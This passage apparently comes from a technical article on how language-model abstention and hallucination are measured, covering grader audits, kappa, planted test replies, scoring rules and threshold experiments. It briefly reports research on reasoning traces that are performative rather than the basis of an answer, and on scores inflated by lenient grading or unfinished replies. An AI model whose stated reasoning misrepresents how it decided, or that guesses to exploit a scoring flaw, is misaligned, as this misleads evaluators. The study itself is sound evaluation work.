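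Other researchers measure uncertainty in the model's output probabilities. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) found that the pattern of uncertainty along the trace strongly predicted whether the final answer was right, in mathematics and logic. But writing a trace can create confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) asked a vision-language model for reasoning and an answer several times in one conversation. After a single round, the model put almost all its probability on its answer, although the only new information it had was its own writing. Repeating a question in the same conversation therefore does not test what the model knows. For Althoubi's 8-billion-parameter model, answers with a higher probability were more likely to be right when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on.

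A trace may also record reasoning that had no part in choosing the answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tests for this by cutting the trace off at various points and forcing an answer at each. It also trains classifiers to predict the final answer from the model's activations, then compares the forced answers and the predictions with what a reader could infer from the text so far. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) similarly compares the answer the model has internally committed to with the one its text has revealed at each step of the trace.

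If the model would have said "five" before writing anything about the handbook, the reasoning that follows can't be the basis for its answer. The answer still isn't necessarily a guess, because the model could settle on "five" just as early by remembering the policy as by having a habit of saying "five". To find out which it was, the examiner would have to ask for something harder to guess, such as the date the policy began.

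## Checking the grader against human judgement

A grader's mistakes can change the result of a whole test. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and in 150 of its replies it says it doesn't know and then guesses. If 20% of those guesses are right, a grader that scores the guesses will count 30 more correct answers than one that treats all 150 replies as abstentions, which adds 3 percentage points to the model's accuracy. Haas and colleagues report that o3 and GPT-5 differ by only 0.7 percentage points in accuracy on SimpleQA Verified. If each error carries a penalty of 3 points, the model also loses 360 points for its 120 wrong guesses under the first grader and none under the second.

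A general check of the grader can easily miss this, because a grader that mislabels only the 30 lucky guesses still agrees with a careful person on 97% of the 1,000 replies.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

An audit compares the grader's labels with labels that people give to the same replies:

1. Draw replies at random, with the same number from each model, to estimate how often the grader is right overall.
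2. Draw a separate sample of hard cases, such as replies on which two graders disagree, or replies that contain both an admission and an answer.
3. Hide the model's name, the test condition and the grader's label. A rater who knows that a reply came from a cautious model may see an abstention where there is none.
4. Have two people label each reply independently from the written rubric. They should settle their differences afterwards and keep the original labels.
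5. Report how often the grader matches these labels on whether the reply attempted an answer. Then report agreement on correctness, using only the replies that both treat as attempts.
6. Recompute the test's main result with a second grader.

The random sample can't replace the hard cases because it contains too few of them. If 5% of replies admit ignorance and then guess, a random sample of 240 contains only about 12 such replies.

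The two agreement figures are worth separating because one kind of error raises the model's score and the other lowers it. The score is too high if the grader classifies "my guess is six days" as an abstention and so omits a penalty the model should have received. It is too low if the grader marks "one working week" wrong when the reference answer is five days.

### Cohen's kappa and a worked example

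Agreement can be high just because one label is very common. If 90% of the replies are abstentions, a useless grader that labels every reply an abstention agrees with a careful person 90% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of replies on which the two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if they labelled independently but each used every label as often as they actually did. For the useless grader, pₑ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so kappa is 0. If another grader, like the person, labels 90% of replies as abstentions, and the two agree on 96% of all replies, then pₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.14/0.18, or about 0.78. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than expected by chance.

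*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports an audit much like this one, done for a study of whether open models abstain more when the prompt states a stricter threshold. The study's main grader was Qwen3-30B, with a version of SimpleQA's grading prompt. A second language model, gpt-oss-20b, and a simple keyword rule served as checks.

Moon labelled 300 replies from 12 versions of four small models without seeing which model had written them or how the graders had labelled them. Of these, 240 were random and 60 were replies on which the main grader and the keyword rule disagreed. Claude labelled the same replies separately and matched Moon's labels on 97.3% of them, and Moon then settled the eight differences. The table shows how often each grader matched the final labels, with kappa in brackets:

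| Grader | 240 random replies | 60 disputed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B (main grader) | 97.1% (0.95) | 86.7% (0.79) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% (0.93) | 83.3% (0.75) |
| Keyword rule | 83.8% (0.74) | 10.0% (−0.23) |

On the disputed replies, the main grader was right 52 times, the keyword rule was right 6 times, and neither was right twice. The keyword rule scored low partly because this sample contains only replies on which the two disagreed, so at most one could be right about each. The samples should therefore stay separate. Pooling them would give the keyword rule a score of 69%, which doesn't reflect its accuracy on either ordinary or hard replies.

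The audit is good evidence that the main grader is reliable, but it has limits. The final labels come from one person and a language model. The prompts for the randomly sampled replies all used the same wording. There were 240 of these replies, so the true agreement could be anywhere from about 94% to 99%.

Moon also reported agreement separately for the two questions, but it compared graders with each other, not with people. On 3,297 replies, gpt-oss-20b agreed with the main grader 97.5% of the time about whether the reply was an attempt and 98.2% of the time about correctness. The keyword rule agreed with the main grader 93.8% and 92.9% of the time, respectively. The two language models' agreement on correctness ranged from 92.2% to 99.5% across the 12 versions. A grader that is less reliable on one model's replies can distort a comparison between models, so an audit should report agreement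 for each model.

### Abstentions that the reply never declares

The keyword rule did badly mainly because models often abstain without using a standard phrase. The rule searches the reply's first sentence for ten phrases, including "I don't know", "not sure", "unable to answer" and "abstain". If it finds one, it labels the reply an abstention. Otherwise, it checks for the reference answer and marks the reply wrong if that answer is missing.

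"The handbook does not say" contains none of the ten phrases, so the rule would mark it wrong. If the model adds "but my guess is five days", the rule would mark it correct. The rule would also mark "Study leave varies between employers, and HR can confirm yours" as wrong. In that reply, the model gives no answer but doesn't say it is declining.

Moon counted an abstention as undeclared when the main grader found no answer in the reply but the first sentence had none of the rule's phrases. Undeclared abstentions made up 7.7% of replies and declared ones 12.7%, so the rule missed more than a third of all abstentions. It detected almost none from three of the four model families, although the main grader found that they abstained on about 3% to 12% of questions.

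The rule also makes the opposite mistake of counting attempted answers as abstentions. In 1.6% of replies, the first sentence contained one of the phrases but the main grader found an attempted answer. For example, the rule would count "I'm not sure, but six days" as an abstention, which would let the model guess without being penalised for a wrong answer, as described earlier.

A longer list of phrases would help only a little. Adding "does not say" would catch the plain abstention about study leave. But it would also count "The leave section does not say, but page 12 gives five days" as an abstention, even though it answers the question.

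Language-model graders can misjudge replies that hit the length limit before reaching an answer. The main grader often counted these as abstentions. One partly trained version of SmolLM3 hit the limit on 99% of its replies and scored better than a model that always abstains. Moon attributes this score to the unfinished replies. An examiner should count such replies separately or raise the length limit.

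A keyword rule works well if the examiner can set the format of the reply. When Moon told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the rule and the main grader disagreed about abstention on 0.4% of replies. However, that instruction made the models abstain far more often, so it changes the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

### Recomputing the result with another grader

Moon recomputed the main results with the keyword rule, because an agreement figure doesn't show whether the grader's remaining errors affect the conclusion. Most held, including the finding that, at a stated threshold of 75%, all 12 versions scored below a model that always abstains.

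Two comparisons between the models' decisions and their own confidence did not hold. In one, using the main grader's labels, models answered an average of 6.2 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. Using the keyword rule, they answered 3.2 points less often.

This reversal doesn't prove that the original finding was wrong, because the keyword rule did much worse in the audit. A second grader should be one that has passed the audit. Using gpt-oss-20b would be a fairer check, but Moon ran it on only a sample of the replies, so we don't know whether the two findings would hold.

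How a grader labels abstentions can matter more than how it judges correctness. Moon scored 1,000 replies from the final version of OLMo 3 in two ways, both with a penalty of 3. The average was −0.23 points per question with the main grader's labels and −0.54 with a score that used the keyword rule to identify abstentions. Of the 0.31-point difference, 0.27 came from how abstentions were labelled. The main grader labelled 143 replies as abstentions that the rule treated as answers, and the rule labelled 64 as abstentions that the main grader treated as answers.

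An examiner can also use the audited replies to correct a model's score. For each audited reply, the examiner subtracts the points the grader gave from the points the human label would have given, then adds the average difference to the score. Moon did this for each of the 12 versions, and all of them still scored below zero. But the correction is rough, because each version has only 20 random replies. If the grader labels one wrong answer among them as an abstention, the estimate moves by 3/20, or 0.15 points.

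### When both raters make the same mistake

Human raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. In Sadi and colleagues' study of incomplete questions, two raters labelled the same 120 factual replies and agreed on 92.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.853, which most researchers would accept.

Yet both raters had misapplied the rubric. Under the rubric, a reply that only asks for clarification is an abstention, but they had marked nearly all such replies as errors and a few as correct. The set that both had labelled included 19 of these replies. The raters gave each one the same wrong label, so all 19 counted as agreements in the kappa calculation. That leaves at most 92 of the 120 replies (77%) where the raters agreed on a label that could have been right.

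Sadi and colleagues found the problem by comparing the labels with the rubric's definitions instead of with each other. They reviewed 468 replies that contained wording typical of a refusal or a request for clarification, and changed 247 labels to abstentions. Replies that also offered an answer kept their original labels.

The audit raised the number of abstentions among the 1,420 factual replies to 251, from only four, all of which were empty replies. On the incomplete questions, the share of wrong answers is now 34.5%. It would have been close to 68% before the audit if nearly all the relabelled replies had counted as errors. The old labels would have made it look as if the models never asked for missing information, when they did so about a third of the time. An earlier version of the study had already published figures based on the old labels.

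Counting how often each label occurred would have raised suspicion, because half of the questions lacked information needed to answer them, yet almost no reply was labelled an abstention. The correction may also be incomplete. The reviewers, who had help from an AI system, started from replies whose wording signalled an abstention, so they could have missed undeclared abstentions like those Moon found. To their credit, they published the original label next to every change.

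The raters' kappa for the hedging labels was only 0.498 at first. They reread the definitions and labelled the replies again, as their plan allowed, and then agreed perfectly. The second set of labels may well be better, but the perfect agreement doesn't show how consistently two people new to the definitions would apply them.

### Finding replies with unstable grades

Labelling by hand is slow, so it helps to find the replies most likely to need a person's attention. Haas and colleagues graded each reply ten times at a temperature of 2.0, which is high enough for a grader to produce less likely labels fairly often. A clear reply still gets the same grade nearly every time, while a borderline one might be graded "correct" six times and "not attempted" four times.

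Graders disagreed most about four kinds of reply. In two of them, it was unclear whether the answer was correct. Some replies gave the right answer but added information or corrected the question, and others gave a number that was only roughly right, such as 180 for the stars an astronomer could classify in an hour when the reference answer was 200. In the other two, it was unclear whether the model had attempted an answer. Some replies claimed that the information did not exist or was hard to find, and others hedged or softly refused.

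Repeated grading finds unstable labels but misses ones that are consistently wrong. A grader that excuses "I'm not sure, but six days" ten times out of ten would pass this check, just as the two raters passed theirs.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, measured stability more broadly, with nine leading models as judges. One task was to decide whether replies to political questions hedged, and another was to decide whether they refused to answer. The table gives the share of yes-or-no labels that changed, averaged across the nine judges:

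| Check | Hedging | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Same request repeated ten times | 0.1% | 8.0% |
| Repeated with a random string added to the prompt | 0.1% | 11.8% |
| Opposing arguments given in the reverse order | 0.3% | 7.6% |
| Up to ten rounds of mild doubt | 11.9% | 26.9% |
| Up to ten claims that three reviewers disagreed | 54.0% | 69.2% |
| Up to ten rounds of argument from another model | 64.0% | 67.7% |

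Hedging labels were almost perfectly stable when nobody challenged them. Refusal labels, which are closer to the question of whether a reply attempts an answer, were less stable. The prompts were political and were chosen because a judge could reasonably see them either way, so these rates may not apply to short factual answers.

The first three rows are the relevant ones for an ordinary test, where nobody challenges the grader's labels. The other rows matter when double-checking a grader, because asking it whether it is sure, or telling it that human reviewers disagreed, often changes the label whether or not it was right. The political prompts had no correct labels to check these changes against. The five other datasets in *Jagged Judges* did, and 56–63% of the changes under scripted pressure on those datasets were away from the correct label. An examiner who wants a second opinion should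 start a new conversation and not mention the first grade.

In the same study, the best predictor of whether a label would change under pressure was how many of the nine judges had agreed on it at the start. The average correlation, ignoring its sign, was 0.59, compared with 0.42 for how consistently a single judge repeated its label. Running several different graders once each may therefore be a better way to choose replies for human review than running one grader many times. This benefit is only likely, because the study predicted which labels would change rather than which were wrong, and the correlation was weaker for yes-or-no labels about hedging.

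### A test with planted replies

None of these checks shows whether a judge gives higher or lower marks to answers because they express uncertainty. Testing this requires varying the admission of uncertainty while keeping the answer the same. Earlier examples suggest that the bias could go either way. The grader in KoSimpleQA excused a wrong answer that came with a caveat, while under WildBench's instructions, an honest "I don't know" could get a lower mark than an invented answer.

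The examiner can write replies whose correct grades are known in advance. This set covers every combination of an admission or none with a right, wrong or missing answer, and it also varies where the admission comes. The reference answer is five days, and the grades follow the rule that the final answer counts:

| | Right answer: expect "correct" | Wrong answer: expect "incorrect" | No answer: expect "not attempted" |
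|---|---|---|---|
| No admission | "Five days." | "Six days." | "HR can tell you how much study leave you get." |
| Admission first | "The handbook does not say, but my guess is five days." | "The handbook does not say, but my guess is six days." | "The handbook does not say. HR can tell you." |
| Admission last | "My guess is five days, but the handbook does not say." | "My guess is six days, but the handbook does not say." | "HR can tell you, because the handbook does not say." |

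The grade should be the same in every row of a column. If right answers lose credit when they come with an admission, the grader is penalising uncertainty. If wrong answers with an admission are graded "not attempted", it is favouring uncertainty. A difference between the last two rows means the order of the sentence affects the grade. Errors in the top right cell show the grader misgrades undeclared abstentions.

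Testing the grader on one question isn't enough, because it may handle small numbers well and names badly. With 25 questions there are 225 planted replies, of which 50 combine an admission with a wrong answer. If the grader labels 10 of those 50 "not attempted", it misses 20% of such errors. This reduces their average penalty from 3 to 2.4 and lowers the correctness threshold for answers with a disclaimer from 75% to about 71%. If it mislabels none of the 50 this way, the true rate is probably below 6%.

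The human raters should label the planted replies too, mixed in with real ones. The planted replies should include a few pure requests for clarification, such as "Which company do you work for?" A few of these would have revealed the raters' mistake in the study by Sadi and colleagues before it affected 247 labels.

For an employer who allows only answers from the handbook, all six replies that give a number should fail. The examiner should also avoid testing the grader on the sample replies in its prompt, such as those about Barack Obama's children, because the prompt already tells the grader how to label them. For the same reason, if the examiner fixes a fault by adding a planted reply to the prompt as an example, the next test needs new replies.

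## Reading the results: how often models guess and whether abstention follows the stakes

Grading the replies gives counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Most published scores combine these counts into a single number, and different combinations can rank the same models differently. Even the full counts don't show why a model abstained. It may have had too little confidence in "five days", or it may have abstained only because the prompt mentioned abstaining as an option.

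### One set of results, several rankings

Readers can work out most other measures from the shares of right, wrong and withheld answers. *Coverage* is the share of questions the model answers, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. A model that answers 40 questions out of 100 and gets 10 of them wrong has a coverage of 40% and a selective risk of 25%. Readers need both figures because a model can bring its selective risk close to zero by answering only the easiest questions.

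Many reports give a "hallucination rate" instead, but its denominator varies. AA-Omniscience, a factual test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all replies that are not correct, including abstentions. The test's main score, the Omniscience Index, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which amounts to an error penalty of 1.

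The table applies these measures to four leading models of late 2025, using the SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues obtained without a scoring rule in the prompt. The inputs are rounded, so the ratios are approximate.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Selective risk | Wrong as a share of all replies that are not correct | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% | 97% | 43 |
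| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% | 86% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% | 92% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% | 48% | 7 |

Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest selective risk (28% of the answers it gave were wrong) and, by the AA-Omniscience definition, the highest hallucination rate (97%). It was right more often than the other models, but it almost never abstained when it didn't have the right answer. Someone who sees only the 97% might think that nearly all of its answers are false. Claude Opus 4.5 has by far the lowest hallucination rate on this definition, yet 45% of the answers it gave were wrong.

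Selective risk is the relevant figure for an employee who has just received an answer. The AA-Omniscience rate is more useful to a developer who wants to know what a model does when it lacks the answer. But that rate compares models on different questions, because its denominator covers 29% of the test for Gemini and 63% for Claude. Gemini's failures are presumably on harder questions, where errors may also be harder for a model to detect.

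Models with similar values in the last column can behave differently. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude are within five points of each other, although Claude withheld a third of its answers and the other two very few.

A high abstention rate can also make a model look more careful than it is. Moon gave four small open models 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified and told them to abstain if they were less than 75% likely to be right. OLMo 3 7B abstained on 88% of the questions, compared with 11% to 24% for the other three, but all 24 of its answers were wrong. Without the rule, it got about 6% of the questions right, so a random 24 would have included only one or two it could answer. Abstaining reduced its errors, but there was no sign that it was choosing the questions it was more likely to get right.

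### Abstentions that cost a right answer

When an answerable question goes unanswered, the user loses something only if the model would have been right. The examiner can estimate how often this happens by running the same questions twice, with and without the option to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues did this with GPT-4o on 1,000 four-option questions based on SimpleQA:

| | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Selective risk |
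|---|---|---|---|---|
| No option to abstain | 63.7% | 36.3% | 0% | 36.3% |
| Option to abstain | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 30.9% |

With the option to abstain, GPT-4o gave about 229 fewer wrong answers and about 337 fewer right ones. Its selective risk fell by only about five points, although it answered fewer than half of the questions. The option raises the total score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.5 times (337/229) the credit for a right one. With a penalty of 1, GPT-4o would have scored better by answering everything. With a penalty of 3, it scored better with the option, but it would have scored better still by abstaining on every question.

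Much of this caution comes from the prompt, which told GPT-4o that it was better to be safe than sorry and that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. The 56.6% therefore reflects the prompt as much as the model.

Pan and colleagues (ICLR 2026) propose a *refusal index* that measures which questions a model abstains on, regardless of how often it abstains. The index is the rank correlation between the model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting it wrong. They estimate it from two runs of the test. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and around 0 if the two are unrelated.

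The index lets readers compare a bold model with a cautious one, but they also need selective risk because the index doesn't show whether either model abstains enough. Suppose a model's chances of getting four questions wrong are 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%, and it refuses them 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, respectively. Both lists rank the questions in the same order, so the index is 1. But the model still answers the last question 80% of the time, despite a 90% chance of getting it wrong.

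### AbstentionBench and reasoning models

*AbstentionBench* covers more kinds of gap than a factual quiz. Researchers at Meta reviewed 82 existing datasets and chose 20, including several they adapted, with more than 35,000 questions in total. The questions cover six reasons to abstain: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the answer may have changed since training, the matter is subjective, the context omits necessary information, or the user's intent is unclear. In one example, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

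Across the 20 models, recall (the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained) ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical set, so an average over the datasets is a poor guide to how models handle any one kind of gap. Size made almost no difference within the Llama 3.1 family, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

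The best-known result comes from the Meta team, which found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were made from. They also abstained less on mathematics and science questions that the team had made unanswerable by deleting the information before the final sentence. The reasoning models often invented the missing information, or expressed doubt in their working and then gave a definite answer. Letting them write more working raised their accuracy but generally made them abstain even less.

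Comparing each model with its own predecessor is a good design because it removes most other differences. But the 24% figure comes from two open models from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about the reasoning models people use now. The judge that identified abstentions also matched human labels on only 88% of the replies the team checked.

A smaller comparison from 2026 points in the same direction. Moon gave 100 answerable questions, with a stated threshold of 75%, to two versions of OLMo 3, one that reasons first and one that doesn't. The reasoning version abstained on 35% and the ordinary version on 69%. But 17% of the reasoning version's replies ran out of space before reaching an answer, and the grading rule counted these as abstentions. Without them, its rate was about 18%. These questions all had answers, so a lower rate isn't necessarily worse. The reasoning version scored lower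 with a penalty of 3, at −0.43 points per question against −0.29, but 100 questions are too few to draw a firm conclusion from that gap.

### Four frontier models with a stated threshold

A count of abstentions can't show whether a model weighs its confidence against the penalty for an error. A model that does so should abstain more when the prompt states a higher correctness threshold. Kalai and colleagues tested this with the same four models and all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They told the models to abstain if their answer was less than 50%, 75% or 90% likely to be right, and said that an abstention would earn that percentage of a mark. These thresholds correspond to error penalties of 1, 3 and 9. In another condition, with no penalty, they told the models never to abstain.

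The models abstained more at each higher threshold in every case but one. Even so, at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, the score a model gets by abstaining on every question.

The scores also put a lower limit on each model's selective risk. If a model attempts a share A of the questions and a share r of its answers are wrong, its average score with error penalty L is

S = A(1 − r) − A × r × L

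Solving for r gives

r = (1 − S/A)/(1 + L)

When S is negative, r is smallest if A is 1, meaning that the model answered everything. The models did abstain on some questions, so the true values of r are higher than these minimums:

| Model | Score, L = 3 | Score, L = 9 | Minimum selective risk, L = 3 | Minimum selective risk, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 | 26% | 25% |
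| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 | 33% | 23% |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 | 29% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 | 30% | 20% |

With a stated threshold of 90%, at least a fifth of each model's answers were wrong, which is at least twice the 10% at which answering breaks even. The threshold moved abstention in the right direction, but not nearly far enough. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. But the models may also have had a fair idea of their chances of being right and not applied the threshold to them. A negative score is compatible with both explanations.

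Stating the rule did have some effect on the models' answers. At a penalty of 1, all four scored higher when the prompt included the rule than when it didn't. Grok 4 improved the most, from 0.02 to 0.22.

### What the agreement method gains

Kalai and colleagues used the same experiment to ask which kind of score would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The method is the two-answer check described earlier, in which the model judges whether its own two answers are consistent and abstains if they are not. When the prompt forbids abstention, the model chooses the better of the two.

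The table shows average scores without the method and then with it:

| Model | Rule not stated, L = 0 | Rule not stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

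The method lowers the score only in the first column, which shows ordinary accuracy. When the grading rule is stated, the method helps even if errors carry no penalty, and Kalai and colleagues take this as an argument for open rubrics.

That argument is only partly convincing. In the second column, the method also raises scores under an error penalty that the prompt never mentions, and for three of the four models the gain is larger there than with the rule stated. So penalising errors is enough to reward the method. The gain in the third column comes from picking the better of two answers, not from abstaining. The open rubric lets a single system guess when errors aren't penalised and hold back when they are. The method also takes three model calls per question instead of one.

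### Small open models and the words "I abstain"

Moon used the same wording for the rule and got a very different result. The tests covered 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 general-knowledge questions. In half of the conditions, Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The table gives the average share of questions on which the models abstained:

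| Prompt | No rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At the 75% threshold, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, though under the rule abstention should rise with the threshold.

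Abstention had little room to rise from 93%, but it didn't rise without the line either, where it had plenty of room. Moon also tested eight other open models. Four of them abstained on only 38% to 66% of the questions with the line in place, and raising the threshold added at most 3.4 points for any of them.

Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than changing the threshold did. With the threshold held at 75%, one paraphrase of the rule produced 35% abstention and another produced 10%. An instruction to say "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer, with no threshold, produced 55%.

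Moon then checked individual questions for decisions that contradict each other. Suppose a model declines to give a study leave figure when it needs to be 50% sure, but answers "five days" when it needs to be 90% sure. No single estimate of its chance of being correct justifies both decisions. Without the "I abstain" line, such reversals occurred on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the released version of OLMo 3. Some may occur because the model's decisions vary from one reply to the next. When Moon sampled five replies per question from that version, it made the same decision all five times on only 45% of the questions. The test also can't rule out that the stated threshold changed the model's estimate of its own chances.

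A model might ignore the threshold because it can't estimate how likely it is to be right. Moon therefore showed each model its own answer, along with the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, the model should give the answer at a 50% threshold and withhold it at 90%. On Moon's measure of this response, where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037.

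Two of the model families gave their own estimate about as much weight as the stated probability. They did better, scoring 0.18, when the prompt described the choice in the abstract without a real question. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 with real questions. But their ability to apply a stated probability did not carry over to ordinary questions, where their abstention rose by only 3.4 and 2.6 points when the threshold went from 50% to 90%.

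The models did have usable information about whether their answers were right. Moon asked each one whether its answer was true, converted the probability it put on "true" into an estimated chance of being right, and had a separate program apply the threshold. At thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, this program answered 46%, 17% and 4% of the questions, and 71%, 82% and 89% of those answers were right. Ideally, the models themselves would also answer fewer questions, more accurately, as the threshold rises. These results are somewhat optimistic because Moon used graded answers from the same question set to make the conversion. When Moon based the conversion on one question set and applied it to the other, the program sometimes did worse than if it had abstained on every question.

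### Why the two experiments disagree

Kalai and colleagues found that models abstain more as the threshold rises, but Moon found that they don't. Different questions probably don't explain the disagreement, because Moon also ran four of the small models on SimpleQA Verified with the frontier study's procedure, and none abstained detectably more at a 90% threshold than at 75%.

The remaining explanation is a difference in the models. Kalai and colleagues used far larger models that reason before they answer, whereas most of Moon's have at most 8 billion parameters and had to reply within 256 tokens, about 200 words. Size alone doesn't seem to be enough, because two models with 32 billion parameters also failed to adjust their abstention to the stakes. The reasoning version of OLMo 3 didn't clearly adjust either, as its abstention went from 35% to 38%. Perhaps a model needs both size and reasoning,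 or some other part of how companies train their leading models.

Neither study tested the "I abstain" line on frontier models, so these results don't show how much a frontier model's abstention would depend on it. When the penalty for a wrong answer was three points, the models in both studies scored below a model that always abstains, except for OLMo 2 32B, one of the larger open models, which scored +0.33.

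### Confidence as a cause of abstention

Kumaran and colleagues present good evidence that models' abstentions are related to their confidence, even though models respond so poorly to stated thresholds. They took GPT-4o's confidence from the run in which it had to answer, then used those values to predict which questions it would decline when it was allowed to abstain. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%, and each extra 10 points of confidence made abstention about 12 points less likely. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of question difficulty or any other factor they measured.

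To test whether the correlation was causal, they intervened in another model, Gemma 3 27B. They recorded its internal activations on 50 questions it answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other, then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on 500 new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence.

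The effect is large, but Kumaran and colleagues sorted the 50 questions by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in the option to abstain, so the difference they added may partly represent the tendency to abstain itself. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to answering, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

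The intervention also shows that abstention only loosely followed correctness. At the low-confidence extreme, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. At the high-confidence extreme, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. The additional answers were therefore right about half the time, not much less often than those it gave at the low-confidence extreme.

Kumaran and colleagues also stated thresholds from 0% to 100% in the prompt. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose but, according to Moon, it abstained on 47% of the questions even at a threshold of 10%. The questions had four options, so the most likely option always had at least a 25% chance of being correct, and the model should never have abstained at that threshold. With the same prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases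 of the prompt and kept the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at 100%.

Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same gap between confidence and stakes using *RiskEval*, a test described in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* According to Moon's summary, abstention rates barely changed with the stated penalty for errors, but scores improved when the researchers afterwards applied a threshold to the models' stated confidence. The evidence is consistent with a model abstaining when its confidence is below some internal cutoff, which moves too little in response to stated stakes but can move a lot when the wording changes.

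### When the prompt offers "Unknown"

Multiple-choice tests often include an "Unknown" option so that models can abstain. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, argue that the option itself makes models abstain on problems they can solve. They asked three models to decide whether conclusions in logic problems were true or false, then added "Unknown" as a third choice. The models chose it 34.5% of the time, although every problem had a definite answer, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average. The same change had little effect on four-option questions about science, medicine and other subjects.

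When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain and repeated the problems the models had abstained on, the models got about 66% right. The researchers conclude that the abstentions reflect a bias rather than an inability. But random guessing would get half of these problems right. With the correction for chance described earlier, a score of 66% suggests that the models could solve about (0.66 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 32% of them and were guessing on the rest.

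Subtracting a point for each wrong answer gives a fairer comparison, because a coin flip then earns nothing on average. These figures come from the published shares for the two problem sets, FLD and FOLIO:

| Model and problem set | Chose "Unknown" | Right, without → with the option | Right minus wrong, without → with the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 42.4% | 78.4% → 53.0% | 56.8 → 48.4 |
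| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 69.4% | 61.9% → 23.2% | 23.8 → 15.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 38.6% | 76.5% → 54.1% | 53.0 → 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 19.4% | 87.0% → 75.4% | 74.0 → 70.2 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 22.2% | 84.2% → 72.0% | 68.4 → 66.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 15.4% | 88.0% → 79.2% | 76.0 → 73.8 |

On this measure the average loss is about 5 points instead of 19.8. When given the option to abstain, the models lost some correct answers they had a basis for, but most of the fall in accuracy came from giving up guesses that would have been right by luck. That part of the fall is desirable if the test is meant to separate knowledge from luck.

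Models also chose the extra option nearly as often when Ling and colleagues replaced its label, "Unknown", with a random word, "Cerulean". One model wrote that it was using the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". The researchers treat this as evidence that the extra option triggers abstention whatever its label. The result is equally consistent with genuine doubt, since an unsure model may choose any third option to avoid guessing.

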